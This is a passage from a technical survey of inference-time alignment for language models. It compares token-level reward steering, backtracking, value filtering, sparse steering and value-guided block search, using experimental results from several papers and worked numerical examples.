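| Method | Summaries (GPT-2 Large) | Dialogue (Llama 2 7B) | General instructions (Zephyr 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
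| Base model | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| Best-of-N | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

PARGS clearly improves on ARGS for summaries, but the difference on dialogue could easily be due to chance. Best-of-N, which needs only a response-level score, does best by a wide margin on two of the three tasks. But it generates ten times as much text with the base model, so the main reasons to steer each token here are to use less compute and to be able to stream the response.

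### Writing the reward as a sum over tokens

GenARM makes the token scores part of the reward model's definition. The reward model is itself a language model, π_r, and its score for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens:

r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_1…y_(t−1)).

Training still compares finished responses, using these sums. To steer, the system samples the next token with probability proportional to

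π(v) · π_r(v)^w.

Xu and colleagues prove that this form can represent any preference over responses. Subtracting log Σ_z exp(r(x, z)), where z runs over all possible responses, from any reward r gives the log-probability of a proper distribution. This does not change the ranking of responses, because the subtracted amount depends only on the prompt. The probabilities must sum to one at every step, so the scores of complete responses determine the scores of all prefixes, which are therefore no longer arbitrary. In the "Yes" and "No" example, only the first row of the table remains possible.

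The proof applies to scores for whole responses, though, and sampling one token at a time doesn't reproduce the exact tilt. If π_r fits the rewards perfectly, its probability for a token gives equal weight to all possible continuations, including ones the base model almost never generates.

For example, suppose token A has one ending that scores 2 and another that scores 0, while both endings of token B score 1. The base model chooses A and B equally often, but after A it writes the ending that scores 2 only 1% of the time. With w = 1, GenARM's rule chooses A 61% of the time and gets an average score of 0.48, slightly worse than the unsteered model's 0.51. The exact tilt chooses A 28% of the time and averages 0.76. This is less of a problem when the reward model starts as a copy or close relative of the base model, as it did in the experiments.

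In those experiments, GPT-4 compared responses to 300 dialogue prompts. With ties counted as half a win, ARGS scored 26.9% against DPO, while GenARM scored 51.4% against DPO and 69.4% against ARGS. Transfer-Q, which generates 20 more tokens after each candidate token before scoring it, scored 33.7% against DPO and took 18 times as long as GenARM.

### Expected or best possible reward?

In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise both PARGS and Controlled Decoding for undervaluing prefixes that could lead to the best response. In their example, one prefix leads to scores of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. Controlled Decoding assigns the first a value of 0 and the second a value of 4, so it steers away from the only response that scores 6. They argue that a value used to improve the base model shouldn't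 depend on which continuations that model tends to produce.

FaRMA estimates the best score still reachable from a given prefix. Its training alternates between ranking finished responses correctly and making each prefix's value equal the highest value among its possible next tokens.

The exact tilt lies between these two positions, because (1/β) · log W approaches the expected reward when β is small and the best reward the base model could reach when β is large. In the example, the exact tilt prefers the risky prefix once β exceeds about 0.34. Aiming for the best reachable reward makes sense only if later steering can find a response that earns it. If the good ending is so unlikely that it never appears among the top candidates, the system will choose the risky prefix and then fail to reach that ending. Errors in the estimates add to this risk, because taking the highest of many noisy values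 tends to select an overestimate.

### The cost of each candidate token

If the base model costs c per token and the reward model costs c_r, scoring k candidates separately costs

c + k · c_r

per token. GenARM and FaRMA avoid the factor k by giving the reward model one output for every token in the vocabulary, as in an ordinary language model. One forward pass on the prefix then scores all the candidates. For the 7-billion-parameter reward models that Xu and colleagues compared, the larger output layer added about 2% to the parameters and 4% to the training time.

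The next table shows Rashid and colleagues' results for FaRMA and several alternatives on 100 summaries, with a base model of about one billion parameters and k = 10.

| Method | Reward-model calls per summary | Total time | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 2 min | 0.98 |
| Controlled Decoding | 603 | 29 min | 1.15 |
| ARGS | 597 | 32 min | 1.46 |
| PARGS | 584 | 31 min | 1.56 |
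| FaRMA | 53 | 5 min | 2.05 |
| DPO | 0 | 2 min | 2.08 |

FaRMA is about six times as fast as the methods that score candidates separately, and it nearly matches DPO's reward, but it takes more than twice as long as the unsteered model. On dialogue, using a FaRMA reward model half the size of the base model cut the time from five minutes to three but lowered the average reward from 1.80 to 1.41. The unsteered model averaged 1.18.

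The delay depends on more than the number of calls. Xu and colleagues found that ARGS took 7.74 seconds to write 128 tokens with ten candidates per step, while GenARM took 7.28 seconds. The gap is probably small because a GPU can score ten candidates together in little more time than one, as it can when a guardrail monitors many responses. The extra computation would still reduce the number of users a busy server could handle.

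Using a small reward model can also reduce the computation added by separate calls. In the PARGS experiments, scoring ten candidates with a reward model a twentieth the size of Llama 2 7B added an estimated 47% to the computation, whereas one pass through a reward model as large as the base model adds 100%. But the 47% estimate assumes that the reward model processes only the new token each time. The experiments used DeBERTa, which processes text in both directions, so it would normally have to reprocess the whole prefix for every candidate.

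Despite these costs, ARGS is still often used for comparison. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses it as the token-level baseline, with 25 candidates per step.

### Does a small reward model hold back a large base model?

Steering lets a developer train a small reward model and use it with a base model too large to fine-tune. Shen, Mao and colleagues argue in *LLMdoctor* (AAAI 2026) that the large model then imitates the small one, which limits it to the small model's abilities. They also criticise training token scores to add up to one preference score per response, because the reward model may give credit to neutral words such as "and" or "the" to make the total high enough.

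The formula shows when imitation would happen. Suppose the large model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, while the small model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With w = 1, the combination chooses the right token 69% of the time. With w = 2, this falls to 36%, and as w increases further, the choice comes to depend almost entirely on the small model. At moderate values of w, the large model's knowledge still affects the choice, but the small model can make the choice worse.

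A reward model that only ranks finished responses is less restrictive, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. The objection applies more directly to GenARM, because its reward model has to represent preferences as next-token probabilities.

Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to steer Tulu 2 base models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and compared the results with fine-tuning each base model directly with DPO. Steering beat DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it recovered a little over 70% of DPO's improvement when responses were scored against those of the smallest Tulu model. Against GPT-4's responses, the figure was between 50% and 60% or slightly more, depending on whether the score corrected for length.

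The small reward model improved a base model ten times its size, which is evidence against a strict limit. But steering fell further behind full fine-tuning as the base model grew, which is consistent with a softer limit.

LLMdoctor uses a different training signal for the smaller "doctor" model that steers the large one. It prompts the large model to be helpful and then to be unhelpful, and measures how much each token's log-probability differs between the two. Tokens with a large difference get a positive reward in responses that people preferred and a negative reward in responses they rejected. All other tokens get zero.

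With a 7-billion-parameter doctor, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model reached a length-corrected win rate of 82.5%, compared with 82.0% for DPO, which is effectively a tie on a benchmark of 805 prompts. On dialogue, LLMdoctor scored 62.1% against GenARM, counting ties as half a win. Rewarding every token instead of only the most distinctive ones lowered its score against DPO from 61.0% to 56.6%, which somewhat supports the complaint about neutral words.

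These results also weaken the ceiling argument. LLMdoctor multiplies the probabilities of the large and small models in essentially the same way as GenARM, so any ceiling imposed by that combination would limit LLMdoctor too. The gap that Xu and colleagues found at 70 billion parameters may have come from how the reward model was trained rather than its size.

Token-level rewards have also improved models that take images as well as text. In *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a GenARM-style reward model with 1.5 billion parameters to steer models with 7 to 27.5 billion. They report gains of 8.6% on a test of general visual understanding and 6.7% on a test for hallucinated objects, with the largest model benefiting about as much as the smaller ones. The large model wrote the preferred responses in the training data by merging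 its answers to several altered versions of each image. The small reward model was therefore trained on information the large model already had. LLMdoctor's doctor model also learns from the model it steers.

None of these experiments tests the objection where it should be strongest, on problems that the large model can solve and the small one can't. Most of the language-model comparisons measure which response a judge prefers, and a 7-billion-parameter model can learn a good deal about tone, format and refusals. A more direct test would measure the large model's accuracy on difficult mathematics or programming problems, without steering and at several values of w. If accuracy fell towards the small model's level at the w needed to improve style or safety, the ceiling would matter in practice.

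## Why small value errors grow over a long response, and how to limit them

Tilting uses an estimated value at every token, so estimation errors can affect a 1,000-token response at 1,000 points. Errors in random directions partly cancel, but errors that always favour the same kind of token add up. Rohatgi and colleagues give two small examples in which steering with an estimate that looks accurate goes badly wrong.

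### An overstated letter

The first example reuses the toy model that picks a, b or c at random and scores 1 if it never picks c. The target is the base model's distribution over successful responses, so each letter should be a or b with equal probability. Suppose the value estimate is exact except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a. Steering then chooses a with probability

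(1 + ε) / (2 + ε),

which is 52.4% for ε = 0.1.

Total variation distance measures how far this output is from the target. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of responses. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same response. In this example, the distance grows in proportion to ε√T, where T is the length, until it approaches 1. This is because the surplus of a's grows in proportion to T, while the random variation in their number grows only in proportion to √T.

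| Letters | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, steered | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | 15.8 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

Every steered response still scores 1, because the estimate after a c is correctly zero, but the error changes how often each successful response appears. At 10,000 letters, at least half of the responses the target would produce become at least 85,000 times too rare. A safety value that slightly overrates stock phrases could similarly make responses less like the base model's as they get longer, while keeping them just as safe.

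### A value that lags by one token

In the other example, the base model writes each token as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. With β = T, each 1 multiplies a response's target probability by e, so the exact tilt writes a 1 about 73% of the time. To choose each token, the exact tilt uses W, the average exponentiated reward over all the ways the base model could complete a prefix. Suppose we instead estimate W for each prefix by using the true W of the prefix one token earlier. This estimate is always within a factor of 1.9 of the true value, but it is the same for both candidate tokens, so steering leaves the base model unchanged and the average reward is 0.5 instead of 0.73.

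Value networks can take longer in training to judge some positions than others because those positions are harder. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task from blocks of four or five binary digits. The last digit of each block is 1 if the digits before it contain an odd number of 1s, and a response succeeds only if every block ends in 0. The second-to-last digit is therefore the choice that matters, but the value networks learned to recognise a failed block from its last digit much sooner than from its second-to-last. A system steered by a network that recognises failure only from the last digit gets half the blocks wrong, so it completes ten blocks correctly about once in 1,024 attempts.

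### When errors don't compound

Let V̂ be the estimate. Steering multiplies each token's base probability by V̂ for the new prefix and divides by a normaliser,

N = Σ_v π(v) · V̂(prefix, v),

so that the probabilities sum to one. If N equals V̂(prefix) at every step, each estimate appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator, and the two cancel. The probability of the whole response is then

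π(y) · V̂(y) / V̂(start).

The intermediate estimates have disappeared, so their errors can't accumulate. An estimate with this property is called consistent. Its expected change under the base model is zero, so it is the exact value of the reward defined by its scores for finished responses. If that reward is slightly wrong, the output is slightly wrong, but the error doesn't grow with response length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if a consistent estimate is always within a factor κ of the truth, the total variation distance is at most √(2 log κ). For κ = 1.1, this bound is 0.44 at any length. Their bound for other estimates is T times larger.

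In the three-letter example, N is about 5% above V̂(prefix) after a b and about 5% below it after an a, so the errors don't cancel. Ordinary training on rollouts doesn't enforce consistency. A developer can guarantee consistency by defining the value in terms of the ratio of a fine-tuned model's probabilities to the base model's. But steering with that value is the same as sampling from the fine-tuned model, so the developer still has to train a second language model.

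### VGB: erasing tokens at random

Rohatgi and colleagues' own remedy, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), works with estimates that aren't consistent. At each step, it either erases the last token or adds a new one, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

- Erase the last token: V̂(prefix).
- Add token v: π(v) · V̂(prefix, v).

At the start, the algorithm has nothing to erase, so it always adds a token. The analysed version also pauses at random half the time, which simplifies the proof.

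With the lagging estimate, VGB erases a 0 about 65% of the time and a 1 about 41% of the time, so the estimate helps it decide whether to keep a token even though it comes too late to help choose one.

This corrects errors because the weights are symmetric. When all the weights at a prefix are multiplied by the base model's probability of that prefix, the weight for adding a token equals the weight for erasing it, since both are the base probability of the longer prefix times its estimate. A random walk with this symmetry spends time at each prefix in proportion to the total weight of the moves available there. A finished response has only one move, erasing its last token, with weight π(y) · V̂(y). If V̂(y) is the true final score, finished responses therefore appear in exactly the target proportions over the long run, and errors in the estimates for unfinished responses affect only how long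 the walk takes.

The walk can take a long time. With exact values, the weights for adding a token sum to V̂(prefix), so VGB is equally likely to add or erase a token. It therefore takes about T² steps to reach length T, or about a million for 1,000 tokens. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth and the final score is exact, the theorem requires about T² · (1 + ε)^4 steps per run, ignoring logarithmic factors. Some runs end at an unfinished prefix, and repeating them brings the total to about T³ steps. A modified walk can reduce this to T².

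A second theorem requires accuracy only on average over prefixes of the target's responses, and doesn't need the exact final score. It guarantees that all but a fraction δ of the target's responses keep at least δ / (48T(1 + ε)²) of their proper probability. For T = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a response can still be 580,000 times too rare. The result matters mainly because this worst-case shortfall grows in proportion to length, whereas under plain tilting it can grow exponentially.

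Ordinary training doesn't guarantee even these assumptions. Regression usually limits the absolute error, but the theorems require the error to be small relative to the true value. Suppose only one of 2^40 equally likely responses is correct, and the estimate is zero for the first 20 tokens and exact afterwards. The estimate is never off by more than one in a million, but it doesn't help find the first 20 tokens. Low average error over the base model's responses isn't enough either, because prefixes that lead to success may be rare among them.

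### What backtracking gained in experiments

Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on balanced strings of round and square brackets, then had it complete a 16-bracket beginning unlike most of its training data. Each method below used the same trained value model and produced 3,000 completions. VGB with momentum is less likely to change direction than plain VGB. A step is one addition or removal, except in the fourth row, where each of the eight sampled candidates counts as a step.

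| Method | Average steps | Correct | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-by-token steering | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| Highest-valued of eight sampled tokens | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB achieves high accuracy without losing variety, while always taking the highest-valued token produces the same few answers repeatedly. But if a program can check the finished string, you can rerun token-by-token steering until an answer passes. Each attempt takes 17 steps and is correct 58% of the time, so a correct answer takes about 29 steps on average, far fewer than with VGB.

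The better reason to use VGB is to match the target distribution. On 12 unusual beginnings, including this one, with the true score available at the end, VGB's placement of opening brackets was closer to the target frequencies than token-by-token steering's every time. The average error was 0.25 for VGB and 0.39 for token-by-token steering. Sampling whole responses from the base model until one is correct matches the target exactly, but took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB. VGB saves only about a third of the steps on these short strings, but the saving should grow with length if the base model's success rate falls exponentially. The momentum variant is much faster but matched the target no better than token-by-token steering.

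VGB can also work with a very crude value. To generate sentences without the letter "e", Rohatgi and colleagues set the value to zero once an "e" appeared and otherwise to a constant raised to the power of the number of tokens remaining. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those produced by blocking every token with an "e".

When a small language model wrote tests for Python functions, VGB was more accurate than token-by-token steering when the value model's input was the average of the activations at all the tokens so far. The advantage disappeared when the input was only the last token's activations, perhaps because these mostly reflect recent text. Backtracking can't repair an early mistake if the later values don't reflect it.

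### Filtering out low-value tokens

Value-filtered decoding, from Einbinder and colleagues, removes tokens whose value is below a threshold c and keeps the base model's relative probabilities for the rest:

π_c(v) = π(v) / Z if V(prefix, v) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total base probability of the tokens that pass. To choose each token, the system follows these steps:

1. Draw K candidates from the base model.
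2. Keep the first one whose estimated value is at least c.
3. If none passes, keep the one with the highest estimate.

If the values are exact, filtering never lowers the chance of a safe response, because removing the lowest values raises the average of those that remain. The developer can calibrate c to limit how many safe responses the filter alters, as with a stopping rule.

An error affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold. Suppose estimates can be wrong by up to η. Let M₊ be the base probability of tokens with true values between c and c + η, and M₋ the probability of those between c − η and c. For a single token choice, the largest possible total variation distance from the exact filter is

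max{ M₊ / Z, M₋ / (Z − M₊ + M₋) }.

For tilting with strength β, the largest distance from the exact tilt is at most tanh(βη/2).

With a threshold of c = 0.5 and value errors of at most η = 0.1, the filter makes no error if no token has a value between 0.4 and 0.6, while tilting can be off by 0.10 at β = 2 and 0.46 at β = 10. If instead 30% of the probability is on tokens just above the threshold, 30% just below it, 30% well above and 10% well below, the filter can be off by 0.5, so gentle tilting is safer. These bounds cover one token choice, so they don't show how errors build up over a long response.

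A simulation by Einbinder and colleagues shows the same weakness. They gave 50 tokens different values and added errors that pushed each estimate towards the wrong side of the threshold. When most tokens were far from the threshold, the filter's average true value was 0.24 higher than tilting's. When most were near it, the advantage fell to 0.04, and 58% of the time the filter chose a token that should have failed.

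### Does filtering withstand noise?

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with other methods using three base models and three sets of safety prompts, and gave every method the same value estimates. At similar levels of safety, the filtered responses stayed closest to the base model's responses. They were about as helpful as those from the other methods, and sometimes more helpful.

They then added random noise to the estimates at each token and compared the filter with Controlled Decoding, which tilts. The filter produced a higher share of harmless responses in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and noise level. The exception was BeaverTails at the second-highest noise level, where Controlled Decoding led 90.0% to 89.0%. The next table gives the share of harmless responses without noise and at the highest noise level, where the noise varied twice as much as the estimates.

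| Dataset | Base model | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Tilting, no noise | Tilting, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

The 14 wins are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. The filter was already ahead without noise, and on two of the three datasets noise hurt it more than it hurt tilting. Noise also could do little harm to tilting, because tilting's strength was only 0.2, which changes the ratio of two tokens' probabilities by at most 22% when values are between 0 and 1. Many of the differences are also small compared with their standard errors, which are about two percentage points.

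Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the value estimator's training data and judged which responses were safe, so any consistent mistakes it makes could count in favour of all the methods that use those estimates. The noise was also random, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of systematic error that compounds in the two examples.

### Steering only at uncertain tokens

If each steered token can add an error, steering fewer tokens should slow the growth. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, tilt only where the base model is uncertain about the next token. They measure uncertainty with entropy,

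−Σ_v π(v) log π(v),

and steer when it exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was usually about 1.0, which in natural logarithms is slightly less uncertainty than an even choice among three tokens. At those points, the system scores the ten most likely tokens and multiplies their probabilities by exp(βV). Elsewhere it samples from the base model unchanged.

Using entropy to choose which tokens to steer worked better than choosing them at random, by position or by attention patterns. Steering only the first tokens was competitive on harmful requests, where uncertainty is concentrated early, but not on general requests.

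The value model's training loss is unusual. The standard approach compares every token's value with the response's reward R. Hu and colleagues compare only the average:

L = ((1/T) · Σ_t V_t − R)².

They argue that the standard loss pushes all the values in a response towards the same number. The new loss lets the values differ but doesn't determine each value. For a four-token response with a reward of 1, the values (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both give zero loss, so V_t may no longer be a forecast of the final score.

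Still, the new loss gave better steering in the researchers' tests. When they steered every token, Qwen3-1.7B's average reward on harmful requests rose from −6.47 to 16.25 with the new loss and to 12.99 with the standard one. When they inserted a nonsense phrase halfway through a response, the new model's values dropped by 3.0 to 4.8 standard deviations at the phrase, and the standard model's by 1.3 to 1.6. But a true value would stay low after the phrase, because the finished response would still contain the nonsense. Scores that react locally do well on this test, and they may be useful for ranking the next token even if they are poor forecasts.

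Most base models in the study did best with 20% to 80% of tokens steered. GPT-4o also rated responses to 100 prompts of each type on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Model | Prompts | Unsteered | Every token | Uncertain tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmful requests | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | General instructions | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | Harmful requests | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
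| Qwen3-4B | General instructions | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful requests | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | General instructions | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

Most differences between the last two columns are small, so the clearest gain is in computation. Steering a fifth of the tokens reduces the average number of candidates scored per token from ten to two. Hu and colleagues also combined their method with best-of-N, which cut sampling time by a factor of 5.5 to 18.9 at similar quality but roughly doubled memory use. Steering every token with a high β sometimes made responses worse, and sparse steering was less prone to this.

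Sparse steering can slow the growth of errors but doesn't stop it. If the three-letter error affected only a fifth of 10,000 choices, the total variation distance would be 0.71 instead of 0.98. Sparse steering also fails when the base model gives a bad token a high probability, as it may once it has begun a harmful procedure, because the entropy is then too low to trigger a correction.

### Matching the remedy to the error

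In the three-letter example, a filter with a threshold just above zero removes every c and leaves a and b equally likely, so it matches the target exactly. A threshold of 0.5 would work badly in a 100-letter response, because almost every prefix has a value far below 0.5. No candidate would pass, so the system would take the one with the highest estimate. With ten candidates, it would choose a, whose value is overestimated, about 98% of the time. Filtering therefore works better when the base model usually succeeds, as with safety, than when correct answers are rare.

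Sparse steering doesn't help in this example, because the entropy is 1.10 at every position. A threshold of 1.0 steers every letter, and a threshold above 1.10 steers none.

| Method | Overstated letter | Value one token late | Can the operator stream the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting every token | Drifts further with length | No guidance | Yes |
| VGB, with an exact final score | Approaches the target | Approaches the target | No, because it may erase tokens |
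| Filtering | Exact or very poor, depending on the threshold | No guidance | Yes |
| Tilting only uncertain tokens | Same drift, or no steering at all | No guidance | Yes |

A developer can look for both kinds of error without labels or rollouts by comparing V̂(prefix) with N, the average estimate over the base model's next tokens. The two differ by about 5% in the three-letter example and by 46% in the lagging one. One of the training methods for Controlled Decoding reduces this mismatch directly. But a small mismatch doesn't mean the estimate is right, because it could be the exact value of the wrong reward.

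## Searching over blocks of text with a value model

Another way to limit value errors is to use the value model less often. The base model samples several alternative blocks of tokens without guidance, the value model scores each block, and the search extends only those with the highest values. Blocks can range from two tokens to several thousand.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built such a search for models that reason at length before they answer. It samples N blocks per round and has a width w:

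1. Sample N blocks that start from the prompt.
2. Score each block at its last token.
3. Keep the N/w prefixes with the highest values.
4. Sample w new blocks from each of these prefixes and go back to step 2, until every remaining response is finished.
5. Group the finished responses by their final answer, add up the values in each group, and return the answer with the highest total.

Step 5 is a weighted majority vote. A plain majority vote counts every response equally, and best-of-N returns the response with the highest score.

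The table shows one small search with N = 6 and w = 2. The numbers are invented, and each response is three blocks long.

| Round | Candidates and their values | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.62, B 0.55, C 0.48, D 0.40, E 0.31, F 0.12 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A1 0.70, A2 0.35, B1 0.52, B2 0.20, C1 0.66, C2 0.58 | A1, C1, C2 |
| 3, from A1 | 0.80 (answer 12), 0.30 (answer 15) | 0.80 |
| 3, from C1 | 0.60 (answer 18), 0.25 (answer 7) | 0.60 |
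| 3, from C2 | 0.55 (answer 18), 0.40 (answer 12) | 0.55 |

The answer 18 wins the vote with 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15 against 0.80 for 12, although best-of-N would have returned 12. The base model wrote 18 blocks, as much text as six complete responses. But both responses that answer 18 continue from block C, so one mistake in C could have led to both answers. To get more varied answers, Wang and colleagues split large budgets among several separate searches and pool the results.

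### Why blocks rather than single tokens

The value model can score every token, but the search uses its scores only at the ends of blocks. Wang and colleagues don't guide each token because that would require calling the value model at every token, and because an imperfect model's errors could cascade if each one affected the next choice. They also cite Mudgal and colleagues' finding that selecting whole blocks works better than adjusting the probabilities of each token.

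Longer blocks should also be easier for the value model to rank. Under the base model, the value's expected change at each token is zero, so its changes at different tokens are uncorrelated and their variances add up. A block 100 times as long moves the value about ten times as far, unless the value is already close to 0 or 1. Suppose the value model's error is typically 0.10, and both the errors and the true values follow a normal distribution. The model then picks the better of two blocks 53% of the time if the blocks typically move the value by 0.01, and 75% of the time if they move it by 0.10.

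Measured scores do change slowly. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied a step-level reward model, which scores a solution after each step (here, each paragraph). In over half of cases, scores two steps apart differed by less than 1% of the score range.

With very long blocks, the system can't abandon a bad start until the block ends. Short blocks would be better if the value estimates were exact and scoring took no compute.

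### Training on final answers alone

To train their value model, Wang and colleagues started with about 50,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters wrote 14 solutions to each problem. The researchers cut each solution at four random points and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write a new ending from each cut. After dropping the roughly 10% of problems on which all 56 endings failed, they had 2.5 million labelled reasoning traces.

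Each ending is correct, incorrect or unfinished at the limit of 16,384 tokens. The value model, also with 1.5 billion parameters, predicts this label κ at every token of the ending z, with the loss

L = −(1/|z|) · Σ_h log p_h(κ),

where p_h(κ) is the probability it gives to the right label after h tokens of the ending. The value is its predicted probability of "correct".

This copies the final label to every prefix, as Sharma and colleagues did for their guardrail. But the loss covers only tokens that the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote, so each label comes from a rollout of that model. Text from the larger models only provides varied starting points. The best prediction is therefore the value under the small model, apart from a slight upward bias because the researchers dropped the problems that the small model never solved.

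Nobody has to label individual steps, or even define what a step is. A single DeepSeek response can contain hundreds of line breaks, many of them in the middle of a thought, so labelling every line would take a lot of work and often be meaningless.

### What the search added

The tests used 120 problems from four American school competitions held in 2024 and 2025. The next table gives average accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter base model and N = 256. The response-level model was trained on pairs of finished responses in the same dataset.

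| Scorer | Parameters | Weighted vote over 256 finished responses | Block search with weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1.5 billion | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Response-level reward model | 1.5 billion | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd, step-level | 7 billion | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, step-level | 7 billion | 39.8% | 40.2% |

A single response scored 19.4%, and a plain majority vote scored 39.7%. The value model added 6.0 points to plain voting. Of these, 3.5 came from weighting the votes of finished responses, which needs only a response-level score. Searching over blocks added the other 2.5 points, or three problems out of 120, and the standard deviations of the two results were 1.0 and 1.4 points.

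The response-level model also gained 1.7 points from search, even though it had never trained on unfinished text. This makes it hard to say how much token-level training contributes to the search results. Such training clearly provides many more examples and makes it possible to change the block size later.

When Wang and colleagues chose blocks at random instead of with the value model, but kept the final weighted vote, accuracy was lower at every budget. The vote mattered too, because search brought no similar benefit when they replaced the vote with best-of-N.

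Among block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens, blocks of 4,096 tokens did better than smaller or larger ones on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, at all three budgets tested. The longest responses therefore contain only four blocks. A width of 2 was also consistently best. The block size, the width and the final value model were all chosen using the 2024 AIME problems, but the search gained only one point over plain voting there (72.0% against 71.0%). It gained 7 to 8.5 points on the other three competitions, so tuning on the test problems doesn't explain those gains.

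Some of the gain may come from more responses finishing within the length limit. Up to half of the base model's responses hit that limit, and an unfinished response counts as a failure in training, so blocks that make quick progress should get higher values. Guided responses averaged 11,219 tokens, compared with 12,793 without guidance.

The same value model helped larger base models less. With a 7-billion-parameter model and N = 128, search scored 56.4% and unweighted voting scored 50.5%. With a 14-billion-parameter model and N = 64, search scored 61.0% and unweighted voting 59.6%, but on the 2025 AIME problems search scored clearly lower, at 59.6% compared with 67.0%. Because these comparisons use unweighted voting, they don't separate the effect of search from the effect of weighting.

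### Retraining the value model on guided text

When a value model is trained on the base model's own responses, its training data contains few of the unusually good prefixes that a successful search produces. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, address this with iterative value refinement. They sample four responses per prompt, label every prefix with the reward of its finished response, and train a value model. They then use it to steer the base model, collect new responses and train again. After the second round, the value model's score estimates the reward of the finished response if steering continues, rather than if the base model continues without steering.

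The search keeps B prefixes, samples B blocks from each, and keeps the best B of the resulting B² candidates. On dialogue, two value models trained by other methods on the base model's text reached an average reward of about 2.7. The new method reached 2.8 after one round of training and 3.1 after two, and a third round added little. On summaries, the second round raised the reward only from 4.25 to 4.30. The second round also used more data, which may explain some of the gain, although sampling a fifth response per prompt in the first round had made little difference.

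The reward model that labelled the training data also scored these responses. In a separate check with GPT-4 as the judge, the guided dialogue responses beat the base model's in 77.5% of comparisons, while DPO's beat them in 72.5%. By the paper's estimate, the method used half as much training computation as DPO but eight times as much as the simpler value models.

Liu and colleagues used much shorter blocks than Wang and colleagues, with two tokens for summaries and four for dialogue and general instructions. For summaries and dialogue, they chose the largest block size at which tilting once per block gave about as much reward as tilting at every token. Tilting at every token took 2.7 to 4.4 times as long as tilting at every fourth token.

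### Guiding an agent's steps

*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, applies the same search to an agent that answers questions by repeatedly querying a collection of documents. Here a block is one step by the agent: a query, a summary of its work so far or a final answer. A 4-billion-parameter value model learns from whether the final answer was correct, and its loss excludes the retrieved documents because the agent didn't write them.

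At each step, the agent writes two candidates and continues with the higher-valued one. The system runs only the chosen query, so the second candidate adds some writing but no retrieval. The system runs seventeen such searches in parallel and chooses the answer by weighted vote.

On BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent has to identify something that meets several conditions, accuracy rose from 59.6% for a single run to 70.4%, or about 25 more correct answers out of 230. Weighted voting did better than both plain voting and best-of-N.

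*KARL* also tests parallel sampling without a value model. The agent answers the question N times independently, then reads all N answers and writes a final one. This raised accuracy from 58.5% to 67.5% with 10 runs and to 69.5% with 20. Value-guided search with 17 searches scored 0.9 points higher, a difference of two questions. The two methods were also not tested under quite the same conditions. Parallel sampling used a version of the agent trained on two tasks, and 17 searches with two candidates per step generate more text than 20 single runs. *KARL* therefore gives good evidence that running the agent many times helps, but little evidence that the value model adds much. Parallel sampling also worked on tasks with long written answers, for which voting is unsuitable.

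### When repeated sampling overtakes search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* that guided search starts ahead of repeated sampling and then falls behind. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished response. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage search gained or lost compared with the same number of independent responses from DeepSeekMath 7B.

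| Problems | Value model, 1 response | Value model, 32 responses | Step-level model, 1 response | Step-level model, 32 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Hardest level | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
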